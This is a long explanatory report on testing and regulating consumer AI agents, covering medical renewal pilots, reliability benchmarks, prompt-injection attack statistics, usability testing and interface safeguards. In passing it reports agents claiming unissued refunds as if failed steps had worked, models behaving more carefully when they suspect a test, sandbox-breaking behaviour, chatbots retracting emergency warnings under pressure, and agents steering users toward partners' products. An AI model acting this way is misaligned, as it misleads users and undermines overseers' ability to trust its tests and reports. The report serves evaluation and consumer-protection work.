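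As an invented example, suppose doctors handle a million prescription renewals a year and get 1% wrong, and one in 100 of these errors seriously injures a patient. That makes 10,000 errors and 100 injuries. An agent doing the same work gets only 0.4% wrong in a normal year and, at the same injury rate, injures 40 people. But each year there is a 2% chance that a bad update makes it overlook a dangerous interaction between two medicines. It would then wrongly renew another 20,000 prescriptions before anyone noticed, and one in ten of these errors would injure someone, adding 2,000 injuries.

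On average, the agent makes 4,000 + (0.02 × 20,000) = 4,400 errors a year and causes 40 + (0.02 × 2,000) = 80 injuries. Both figures are lower than the doctors'. In a year with a bad update, however, it injures 2,040 people, about 20 times as many as the doctors do. If the chance of a bad update is 4% instead of 2%, the agent's average rises to 120 injuries a year and the doctors are safer.

Suppose finally that 500 people would suffer serious injury if nobody renewed these prescriptions.

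| Standard | Bad update: 2% chance a year | Bad update: 4% chance a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent human (100 injuries) | Passes with 80 | Fails with 120 |
| Standard of care | Fails, because a careful doctor would catch the interaction | Fails for the same reason |
| What the user would otherwise have | Passes for everyone | Passes for patients with no alternative (500 injuries), fails for those with a doctor (100) |
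| No full autonomy | May only recommend renewals | May only recommend renewals |

Whether an agent meets the first standard depends on its chance of a bad update, which nobody can measure in a short pilot. An agent with a 2% chance of a bad update in any given year would go ten years without one 82% of the time, and an agent with a 4% chance would do so 66% of the time. Ten years without a bad update would therefore barely help to tell the two agents apart.

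Average injuries can also fall while some patients become less safe. Suppose 22% of patients cannot get a doctor, the chance of a bad update is 4%, and everyone switches to the agent. Average injuries fall from 188 to 120, but the 78% who had a doctor are now at greater risk. An authority using the third standard should therefore apply it to each group separately, and might authorise the agent only for people who cannot get a doctor.

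There is good reason to give the worst year extra weight. If 2,000 injuries happen at once rather than over decades, they could overwhelm hospitals and bankrupt the deployer before it has compensated anyone. It is still debatable whether this is worse, since each patient suffers just as much either way.

Utah's rules for Nolla and for Expect Fitness, which offers AI-guided physical therapy, would shorten such a failure. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors must then resume reviewing every case on the platform. This works only if someone connects the injury with the AI and enough doctors are available to take over. A company that had automated a million renewals a year would probably no longer employ enough doctors to do so.

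Deployers can also limit how many people a fault reaches. If the agent in the example sent each update to a tenth of its patients first, and someone noticed the fault before it spread further, a bad update would injure about 200 people instead of 2,000. The agent would then cause an average of 44 injuries a year with a 2% chance of a bad update and 48 with a 4% chance, fewer than the doctors in both cases. But fewer injuries are also harder to notice, so somebody would have to be looking for them.

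## What testing can show before release

Whatever standard an authority chooses, it needs evidence that an agent meets that standard, preferably before the public relies on it. Companies publish many test results, but often not for the service people will use. For example, a developer might test its language model on medical exam questions, while the deployer offers an agent that uses this model, connects to a pharmacy and gets its information from a patient who has forgotten what one of their tablets is for.

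| Object of the test | Typical test | What the test leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model alone | Exam questions or written cases | Tools, users and deception |
| The agent with its tools | Processing a refund in a copy of a shop's systems | How real people ask for things and respond |
| The agent in a lay user's hands | Members of the public use it for a realistic task | Rare errors, because few people take part |
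| The agent facing deceptive content | Testers put misleading material where the agent will read it | Tricks that the testers didn't think of |

A good result for one of these is weak evidence about the others. Few consumer agents seem to have had a test as realistic as the eye-screening trial.

### The Oxford experiment

Studies of health chatbots provide the best evidence that a model's score when tested alone does not predict how well lay users will do with it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache during an evening at the cinema. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

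The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, randomly gave some participants one of three chatbots: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. They told the others to use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. They also gave the chatbots the full scenarios directly. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

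| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | More often than chatbot users | About as often as chatbot users |

People failed to benefit from the chatbots' knowledge for two reasons. First, they left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The chatbots therefore mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about two-thirds of these were wrong.

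Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to chatbots in very similar terms. One conversation ended with advice to seek emergency care and the other with advice to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the models usually reached the human pass mark of about 60%. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions relevant to a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Exam questions supply the relevant facts, which patients have to identify for themselves.

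Simulated patients, played by a language model, named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. They did well in scenarios unrelated to those in which real people did well, so a deployer could not have used the simulations to find out where its users would struggle.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about agents. The chatbots date from 2024, and the participants had no real symptoms to frighten them. An agent also acts instead of giving advice, so its user doesn't have to choose between suggestions. But a patient can still leave out an important detail, and an agent might then renew the wrong medicine before anyone can reject the decision. Doctronic's set questions should reduce this problem. To measure the reduction, researchers would need to run a similar experiment in which real patients request renewals and a clinician separately takes their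 full history.

### Newer health systems

The gap between models and their users may have narrowed since 2024, but later studies have used different designs, so they don't settle whether it has.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The system recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies overall. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to change its advice if friends or relatives had played down the symptoms.

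These were written cases with no real user. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated the test with five models and 17 scenarios. As its title suggests, how often a model seems to fail depends partly on how the test presents the case. The test itself may therefore have caused some of the failures, though the Oxford experiment shows that a test can also make a system look better than it is.

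*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) used simulated patients to test three health chatbots that people in India, Kenya and South Africa use on WhatsApp. The simulated patients were based on the chatbots' real users, including their spelling, mixed languages and money worries. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first but sometimes withdrew the warning when the patient played down the symptoms without adding new facts. One agreed that a mother could wait until morning to take her child to a clinic, although the child had an ear infection and had developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light.

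Simulated patients are unrealistically cooperative by default, so Mittal and colleagues had to tell theirs to push back. Simulation is therefore a good way to find faults before release, but it can't reliably show that there are none, because the simulated patients resist only in the ways someone has thought of.

Some evidence also comes from real users. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. It compared a basic chatbot with two versions of an agent that offers structured preparation for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and the agents' users more often said they felt prepared. This suggests better design can help people give a system the right information. But the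 study compared the AI systems only with each other, and people can feel prepared without making better decisions.

### Succeeding every time

Using tools gives an agent more ways to fail, and the agent may handle the same request differently each time. Researchers therefore repeat each task and measure how often the agent succeeds on every attempt. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

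*Beyond pass@1* (2026) traces this measure to τ-bench, a 2024 test in which an agent plays a customer service representative. GPT-4o completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran a larger version with newer models. They built copies of business systems and wrote 507 tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or updating a car insurance claim. The agent talked to a simulated customer, and software then checked whether the right records, and no others, had changed. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

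| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5's average success rate is only 9 percentage points higher than Kimi-K3's, but Opus 5 is dependable on almost three times as many tasks. A pass mark based on average success would miss most of this difference in dependability. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, so a company could easily produce an impressive demonstration with it.

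If an agent always succeeds at some tasks and usually fails at others, a deployer can restrict it to the tasks it handles well, which is a reason to certify agents one task at a time. Restricting tasks doesn't help if the failures are scattered at random. Opus 5 was also much better at retail tasks (81%) than at bookings (50%), so a single score for "shopping and travel" would be misleading.

Users often have trouble seeing that an agent has failed. Many of the failed attempts ended normally after the agent had changed some records. Most commonly, the agent did not recover from an error message or an unsuccessful search, and it sometimes carried on as if the step had worked. A lay user might then read a message about a refund that nobody has issued.

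In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions and made some tools fail. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but reliability improved only a little. The agents coped well with broken tools, but many had more trouble when the researchers reworded a request, which is worrying for a service whose users have never learned how to phrase requests for an agent.

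In the customer service tasks, the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were not severe. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task. On general tasks such as web research, the agents had not become noticeably better at telling their failures from their successes, which an agent must be able to do to escalate the right cases.

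How reliable an agent must be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable replacement for a person. Most agents for lay users count as replacements, even when they ask for confirmation, because the user's check adds little.

The pass mark should be set before the test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends fixing minimum results in advance and reporting each measure separately. This stops a deployer from choosing a convenient pass mark afterwards, or using quick replies to make up for wrong payments. The tests also need checking. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

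### Deceptive content

Most tests put the agent in a neutral environment, but real shops want to sell particular products. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) built nine imitation marketplaces and asked agents to buy the product that best met a user's stated requirements. Each task had exactly one best answer. One version of the marketplaces only listed the products, while the other also used common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings, fees that appear late and claims that stock is running out.

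Agents bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts on neutral sites and 17.3% on sites that steered them, although the products, prices and requests were identical. The rate for the strongest model in the main comparison fell from 91% to 54%. More capable models resisted steering better, and giving a model more time to reason helped substantially. But in a catalogue of more than 2,000 products, a strong model with plenty of reasoning fell from 90% to zero, and it stopped at the first of 88 pages of results every time.

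A lay user would probably never notice, since the product usually met the basic requirements and was just a worse deal. A partial remedy was to make the agent write down the user's aims before browsing and verify its choice before paying, which raised the best purchase rate in the large catalogue from zero to 80%. Testing of this kind is valuable because the deployer learns what to fix.

Any page an agent visits may contain a prompt injection, a hidden instruction planted by an attacker. Resistance to these attacks has improved quickly. According to Anthropic figures from February 2026, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt in one setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, a later model, in 129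 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure the improvement exactly, but they do show why the number of attempts matters. A reassuring result for one attempt can mislead because a criminal can try again thousands of times at almost no cost.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, more often expressed suspicion that they were in a test than its other recent models did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it seems to be in a test, good results may overstate how safe it is. Tests with real users and ordinary requests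 should have less of this problem because they contain fewer clues that they are tests.

### What a good record proves

Even a perfect result on a realistic test may prove little if the test has too few cases. Utah's pilots show how much the number of cases matters.

Nolla's first pass mark is 95 agreements in 100 cases. Because 100 patients are only a sample, a score of 95 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true agreement rate of about 89% to 98%. Chance can also determine whether an AI passes. An AI with a true rate of 90% would score 95 or more about 6% of the time, while one with a true rate of 95% would fail about 38% of the time.

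Serious harm is much rarer than disagreement, so the ideal result is no serious events at all. Suppose the true rate of serious events is *p* and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing *n* cases without any such event is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians usually rule out values of *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. This gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which they call the rule of three.

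| Result | What it is compatible with, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 95 agreements in 100 cases | True agreement rate of about 89% to 98% |
| 246 agreements in 250 cases | About 96% to 99.6% |
| 991 agreements in 1,000 cases | About 98.3% to 99.6% |
| No serious events in 500 cases | Serious event rate of up to about 0.6% |
| No serious events in 30,000 cases | Serious event rate of up to about 1 in 10,000 |

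The second and third rows show the lowest scores that would let Legion pass its two phases. These scores are much stronger evidence than Nolla's 95 out of 100, and that added strength is appropriate for psychiatric medicines.

Nolla's first two phases cover 500 patients. If none of them suffered a serious event, the true rate could still be 0.6%. At that rate, a service that treated 100,000 people would seriously harm 600 of them. What doctors already know about acne cream makes this unlikely, but the same clean record would be far less reassuring for blood thinners.

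Showing that serious events occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without one. If one serious event occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 cases. Few pilots will be this large, so some of the evidence has to come from monitoring after release.

For a similar reason, the rule that Nolla's AI must miss no hard stops is weaker than it looks. If 10 of the first 100 patients should not receive a prescription and the AI stopped all 10, its true miss rate for such patients could still be about a quarter. If none of the 100 was a hard-stop case, the AI would meet the rule without having been tested on one.

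Examiners can test for a rare danger with fewer cases by adding difficult ones on purpose. If the AI withheld the drug from all 300 test patients who should not get it, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of them. If such patients made up 1% of real requests, it would make this mistake in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests. A few hundred well-chosen cases can therefore be as informative about one danger as 30,000 ordinary ones. But this works only if the test patients behave like real ones, and the simulated patients in the Oxford experiment didn't.

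All these calculations also assume that the cases are independent, that future patients will resemble the early ones and that someone would have noticed any harm. A faulty update breaks the first assumption, and prompt injection breaks the second. Attackers look for whatever the testers missed, so the 129 clean browser scenarios are not a random sample of future attacks. If they were, they would rule out success rates above about 2.3%.

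### Tests made for untrained users

Regulators have long experience with products that lay people use without supervision. Two kinds of test from American medical regulation would suit AI agents well.

**Usability validation.** Before selling a device such as an injector pen or a home blood glucose meter, a manufacturer often has to show that ordinary people can use it safely. The FDA's guidance recommends testing at least 15 people from each main group of users. An injector pen for arthritis, for example, needs testing by people whose hands hurt. Participants use the finished product in realistic conditions, with only the instructions and training that real users would get. Staff watch without helping and pay most attention to critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They then ask participants about each mistake and near miss.

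The test has no universal pass mark. Instead, the manufacturer has to explain why people made mistakes and whether a better design would prevent them. This is sensible because a test with 15 people is likely to reveal common problems but miss rare ones. If one user in five would make a particular mistake, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will make it. If one in 100 would, the chance is 14%.

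For users of an AI agent, a critical task might be understanding that "always allow" lets the agent give out a home address. A test with 15 ordinary sellers might well have revealed the kind of confusion Robb had over this setting. It would have been harder to find by testing Muse alone, because the agent was using a permission Robb had given it.

A company that wants to sell a medicine without a prescription may have to run a self-selection study to show that customers can correctly decide whether it is suitable for them. Researchers show the packaging to a wide range of people, including some who should not take the medicine, ask whether they personally could use it, and compare their answers with a clinician's judgement. This is harder than testing whether people understand the label, because someone may understand "do not use if you have kidney disease" without knowing that they have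 it.

The FDA has refused several requests to sell the cholesterol drug lovastatin without a prescription, partly because too many people chose wrongly in studies of this kind. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his colleagues later tested a web application that applied fixed rules to decide whether a similar drug, rosuvastatin, was suitable for each user. Its decision matched a clinician's for 481 of the 500 people who entered their medical details, or 96%. In late 2024 the FDA adopted a rule that lets manufacturers make a step like this a condition of selling certain drugs without a prescription.

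This is probably the closest existing model for testing AI that prescribes. Researchers could recruit people whose prescriptions should not be renewed, including some who don't know why, and count how many renewals the agent stops. An independent clinician could interview each patient to find out what they had not told the agent.

The same method would work for an agent that spends money. Researchers could ask people to set up the agent for a purchase, then ask what they think it is now allowed to do. If half of them wrongly believed it would check with them before buying a non-refundable ticket, the deployer would have a problem even if the agent followed its settings. The participants should include people who rarely use computers or have trouble reading, since enthusiasts who volunteer for a new app are likely to do better than the general public.

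### When an update voids the result

A test result applies only to the version tested. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three models on questions about breathing problems. It limits its findings to the tested prompts, settings and period, and recommends evaluating each version separately.

A newer model can be worse at a particular job. When Li and colleagues tested models on business tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 63% of attempts at car insurance tasks, while the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 47%. A deployer that switched to the newer model without testing it might have made its insurance agent worse without realising. Better instructions might have closed the gap, but the deployer would first have had to notice it.

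Repeating every test after every update would be slow and could delay repairs to dangerous faults. It may also be impossible. A deployer that changes its model each month and handles 5,000 cases a month will never collect 30,000 cases from one version.

Medical device law has a partial solution. Since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, the plan should describe the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks the changes bring. If a later version follows the plan and passes its tests, the company can release it without a new application. Similarly, the EU's AI Act does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider described them in its original assessment.

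Suppose a company wants its eye-screening software to work with a new camera. Its plan for the update could set aside specialist-graded photographs that the developers may not use for training. The new version would have to detect at least as many patients with the disease as the old one, without referring many more healthy people. If it failed, the company would keep the old version. An update that added a different eye disease would fall outside this plan and would probably need a new review.

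Plans like this suit narrow software best. When a deployer replaces the language model inside an agent, nobody can list in advance everything that will change. The plan could instead specify the tests any new model must pass. The deployer could rerun thousands of stored cases and have a qualified reviewer check those where the decision has changed. It could also repeat the tests with deceptive content and try the new version with a small group of lay users.

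The deployer also needs to control when its agent switches to a new version of the model. If the deployer rents the model from a developer, the contract should let it keep the old version until the new one has passed the deployer's tests. Otherwise, the developer could change how the agent behaves before the deployer has tested the new version.

Doctronic's agreement would benefit from a plan of this kind. If Doctronic replaces the model, doctors should have to approve another 250 prescriptions in every group of medicines, unless Doctronic and the state have agreed beforehand on tests that are at least as informative. Correcting a spelling mistake in the AI's questions should not require new approvals.

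## Designing the interface for people without training

Untrained people already use some machines that make life-or-death judgements. Designers of AI agents can learn from how these machines divide the work.

### Defibrillators and emergency landings

An automated external defibrillator treats cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. If the heart is quivering chaotically, an electric shock may restore a normal rhythm, but a shock is useless for other kinds of arrest. Telling these kinds apart normally takes training, so the device does it. The user switches it on, sticks two pads on the patient's chest where the pictures show, and follows spoken prompts. The device delivers a shock only if its software finds a rhythm that a shock can treat.

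In 1999, Gundry, Comess and colleagues compared how 15 untrained American sixth-graders, aged about 11 or 12, and 22 ambulance staff used defibrillators in a mock cardiac arrest. The children took an average of 90 seconds to deliver a shock, and the professionals took 67. Everyone placed the pads acceptably and stayed clear of the patient during the shock. According to *A qualitative study to identify barriers to deployment and student training*, medical experts once urged caution about letting the public use defibrillators, and the American Heart Association did not clearly acknowledge their safety for lay rescuers until 2000.

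A little instruction still helps. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (2005), Beckers, Fries and colleagues tested 236 new medical students in a mock cardiac arrest before and after a brief lesson, and the students performed better afterwards.

Garmin's Autoland lets a passenger land a small aircraft if the pilot collapses. The passenger presses one button, and the system chooses a runway, alerts air traffic control, lands and stops the plane. Its first real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that the system switched itself on and that the two pilots, who were conscious, chose to monitor it instead of taking over. The plane landed safely. No passengers were aboard, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system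 in 1st use* (2025), so the landing is good evidence that the software works but did not test whether a frightened passenger would find the button.

### Asking only what the user can know

Both devices ask the user for facts that anyone could see, such as whether someone has collapsed, and leave the skilled part to the machine. An AI agent can likewise ask users about their wishes, symptoms and limits without asking them to judge its method.

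| Errand | Question about the agent's method | Question a lay user can answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booking a flight | Accept this fare class? | If your plans change, you will lose the $310. Is that all right? |
| Renewing a blood thinner | Do you have any contraindications? | Have you noticed any unusual bleeding or black stools? |
| Selling a keyboard | Allow access to your profile data? | May I give buyers your home address? |
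| Moving savings | Approve a fixed-term product? | Might you need this money before next December? |

The questions on the right also bring up things the user may never have considered, such as refunds. They cannot supply facts the user doesn't know, so the deployer has to get a missing laboratory result, for example, from another source.

The comparison with a defibrillator has limits. A defibrillator does one thing, everybody agrees on the goal, and the patient will probably die without it. If a shopping agent makes a bad choice, the user might have done better alone. A simple interface makes it easier for more people to rely on the agent, which is a benefit only if the agent's judgement is good. The deployer has to establish that by testing.

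### Seven design measures

Designers can also limit the damage when an agent gets something wrong. The usual measures catch different errors.

| Measure | Catches | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation before serious steps | Actions that conflict with the user's wishes | Errors the user cannot recognise |
| Plain preview of effects | Surprises, such as an address about to reach a stranger | Effects that nobody programmed the preview to show |
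| Spending limit | Large financial losses, whatever their cause | Bad purchases under the limit, and harm that isn't financial |
| Delay and undo | Errors the user notices soon afterwards | Unnoticed errors, and information that has already leaked |
| Safe defaults | Access the user never thought about | Risks the user accepts by changing the settings |
| Escalation to a human | Cases that the agent or a fixed rule flags as difficult | Cases where the agent is wrong but confident |
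| Off switch | A series of errors still under way | Whatever the agent has already done |

**Confirmation.** Approval fatigue limits how much confirmations can do, so an agent should save them for whole plans and serious steps.

**Previews.** A useful preview for Robb's keyboard sale would have shown that the message contained his home address, was going to a stranger and could not be taken back. UK banks offer a modest version when they tell customers whether the name on an account matches the name they typed. This works because the customer knows whom they meant to pay. Direct evidence on previews for AI agents is scarce, and the redesigned display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested barely improved accuracy. Ordinary code should generate the preview from the action, since a language model that has misunderstood the task may also describe the action wrongly.

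Spending limits need no attention from the user once set, so they probably suit lay users better than any other measure. But a limit of $50 per purchase allows $2,000 of losses over 40 purchases, so the user also needs a limit on the total.

**Delay and undo.** UK law gives people 14 days to cancel most online purchases of goods, but the right doesn't cover a flight or a hotel room for a particular date. The law also lets banks hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect fraud. Thirty seconds to recall an email is enough for someone who has just pressed "send", but not for someone who is asleep while an agent works. An agent could instead hold risky messages until the user next opens the app, though the user would occasionally miss a bargain. In its *Call for Input* (2026), the DRCF asked whether cooling-off periods could protect AI users.

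**Safe defaults.** There is strong evidence from outside AI that people keep the settings they are given. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that 86% of new employees at an American company joined its pension plan when enrolment was automatic, compared with 49% of similar employees who had to sign up. Many also kept the plan's low default contribution. A cautious default would therefore protect many lay users who never open the settings page.

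**Escalation.** Fixed rules, such as Nolla's hard stops, work even when the agent cannot tell that it is failing. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* reads the regulators' March 2026 paper as calling for clear thresholds of this kind, especially where an outcome could change someone's legal position.

An off switch can cause harm if it stops an agent halfway through a task. If the agent has cancelled the user's old home insurance but not yet bought the new policy, switching it off leaves the user uninsured. A good off switch would withdraw the agent's access, cancel any pending actions and list in plain words what the agent had and hadn't finished. Designers can also reduce the problem by having the agent act in a safer order, such as buying the new policy before cancelling the old one.

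### The controls in three agents

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the safeguards in an early web-browsing agent that the company later built into ChatGPT. Before OpenAI added them, the agent made 13 errors in 100 test tasks. Five were hard to reverse or potentially serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medicine reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before consequential actions, and in tests it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. In the other 8% it didn't ask, so even an attentive user would have had no chance to stop it.

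Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, first released as a test version in August 2025, works inside the user's browser. Meta's Muse can connect to much more. Users can give it access to apps, emails, calendars and digital wallets, according to TechRadar's *Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products*.

| | Operator at launch | Claude for Chrome at launch | Muse in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
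| Access | The user takes over to enter passwords and card details | The user allows or blocks each website | The user chooses which accounts to connect |
| Confirmation | Before steps such as placing an order or sending an email | Before buying, publishing or sharing personal data | Before sensitive actions, though "always allow" covered more than Robb expected |
| Off limits | Bank transfers and some other high-stakes tasks | Financial services websites, among others | In the UK, details of bank balances, investments and mortgages |
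| Extra check | Pauses on sensitive sites if the user stops watching | Automated detection of suspicious instructions | A second program must approve what Muse sends to the internet |

All three launched with confirmations as a main safeguard, but only the last two rows of the table describe controls that can work when the user isn't paying close attention. Operator's pause only makes the user come back. Putting bank transfers off limits protected every Operator user, including those who would have approved a bad transfer. It also made the agent less useful, and companies tend to remove such restrictions as their models improve.

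### What people say they would delegate

Far more consumers trust AI to advise them than to act for them. As noted earlier, 66% trust AI to compare prices and 11% trust it to place an order, according to the DRCF's *Consumer Interest and AI* report. Lewis Silkin's summary of the report does not name the survey behind these figures. Gartner (2026) also found 11%, but that was the highest share of 322 Americans who would let AI make purchase decisions in any of several low-stakes categories, so the match may well be a coincidence.

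Other surveys give very different numbers. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that 6% of respondents would let an agent buy on its own. Russell's *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption* cites a marketing company's survey which found that 39% of Americans trust agents to make everyday purchases for them. The wording probably explains much of the gap, since "on its own" sounds riskier than "on your behalf".

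People are much more willing to let AI buy things for them when they keep control over each purchase. The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping* covers 2,000 Americans who already use AI to shop. Only 9% would let it buy gifts within a budget without reviewing each one, but another 50% would if they approved each one first.

The best UK evidence is the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, an online survey of 5,026 people in April 2026. Each person considered three versions of an AI service for one part of their finances.

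| Version of the service | All respondents who would use it | Those asked about insurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI recommends, the user acts | 36% | 46% |
| AI acts, with permission each time | 30% | 39% |
| AI acts alone within preset goals | 20% | 24% |

Most worryingly, the people most willing to do without confirmations may be the ones least prepared for a mistake. Among people who used AI at least monthly, 51% of those who trusted it to admit ignorance or avoid misleading them would let it act alone, compared with 21% of those who didn't. The trusting group was also more likely to believe, wrongly, that they would have a formal route to complain after bad investment advice from a general-purpose chatbot. Financially vulnerable people were somewhat keener on the third version than average, at 28%. These results are a good reason to set limits that don't depend on the user choosing them.

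These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may behave differently once a product is free and on their phone. Muse's 10 million downloads suggest that at least some of the caution fades. But it could return quickly, because 60% of consumers in another survey in the DRCF's report said they would abandon a shopping agent after one mistake.

### The regulators' advice to users

When Muse reached the UK, the ICO and the CMA published joint advice for anyone considering an AI agent. Malcolm sets it out in full. The regulators advise users to find the settings that control when the agent needs approval, and say they can start with the most limited mode. They also advise users to check whether each permission covers one task or continues indefinitely, connect only the accounts they need, look for ways to delete what the agent remembers, and think carefully before sharing information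 about other people.

This is good advice, and following it might have saved Robb from his late-night visitor. But it is hard to follow for people who may not know what a permission is. In its June call for input, the DRCF warned that relying on repeated consent requests and individual choice often assumes more interest or understanding than consumers realistically have.

Deployers could do most of this work for the user. The agent should start in its most limited mode if that is the safest. Permissions could expire when the task ends unless the user renews them. The FCA similarly expects AI providers to back up their disclaimers with operational safeguards, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

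### Steering and manipulative design

Designers can also use an interface to steer users towards whatever makes the company money, rather than to help them. Lay users are easier to steer because they have trouble judging what they got.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Luguri and Strahilevitz measured how well manipulative screen designs persuaded Americans to accept a data protection plan. With a neutral screen, 11% accepted. Mild tricks, such as making refusal slightly awkward, raised this to 26%, and aggressive ones raised it to 42%. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild tricks. An agent's permission screen could use the same methods, such as a bright "always allow" button beside a faint "ask me each time", or repeated requests to connect an inbox.

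Agents can steer users in subtler ways. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". If it adapts to each user while pursuing sales, nobody else sees the same recommendations, so the steering is harder to notice. A user whose agent shows them three broadband deals cannot tell that it left out a cheaper fourth. In the FCA's survey, 63% were highly concerned that AI would recommend things that benefit companies instead of them.

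LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reports that Muse launched in the UK with many commercial partners, including Sainsbury's, Asos and Trainline. Users would struggle to find out whether Muse favours these companies, though the partnerships alone don't show that it does.

The CMA's main remedy is disclosure. According to TLT's *Agentic AI*, the CMA's guidance is that businesses should make clear how an agent ranks results, how much of the market it covers and whether commercial relationships influence its recommendations. UK consumer law also forbids an agent to mislead or pressure consumers, whether or not anyone designed it to do so.

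Disclosure may help users less than people hope. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Software won't feel licensed to exaggerate, as those advisers perhaps did, but its users could easily discount its advice too little after reading a disclosure.

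The European Commission's draft Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026 goes further. It would require users to approve individual purchases when the agent's provider is paid for proposing the deal, according to PYMNTS's *EU Targets AI Shopping Agents in Digital Consumer Overhaul*. The rule is clever because it makes paid deals less convenient than unpaid ones, which gives providers a reason to avoid them. But a user who is asked to approve a purchase still can't tell whether the agent left out a better one. To find out, someone would have to test the agent against the whole market, as the CAVEAT researchers did with their imitation shops.

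### Does friction defeat the purpose?

An agent is less useful if it keeps interrupting its user. Gartner's Kate Muhl argues that shoppers won't find AI convenient if they have to verify every recommendation. IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026) reports that in a separate Gartner survey, 54% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check everything it told them, and 62% said its information ended up wasting their time.

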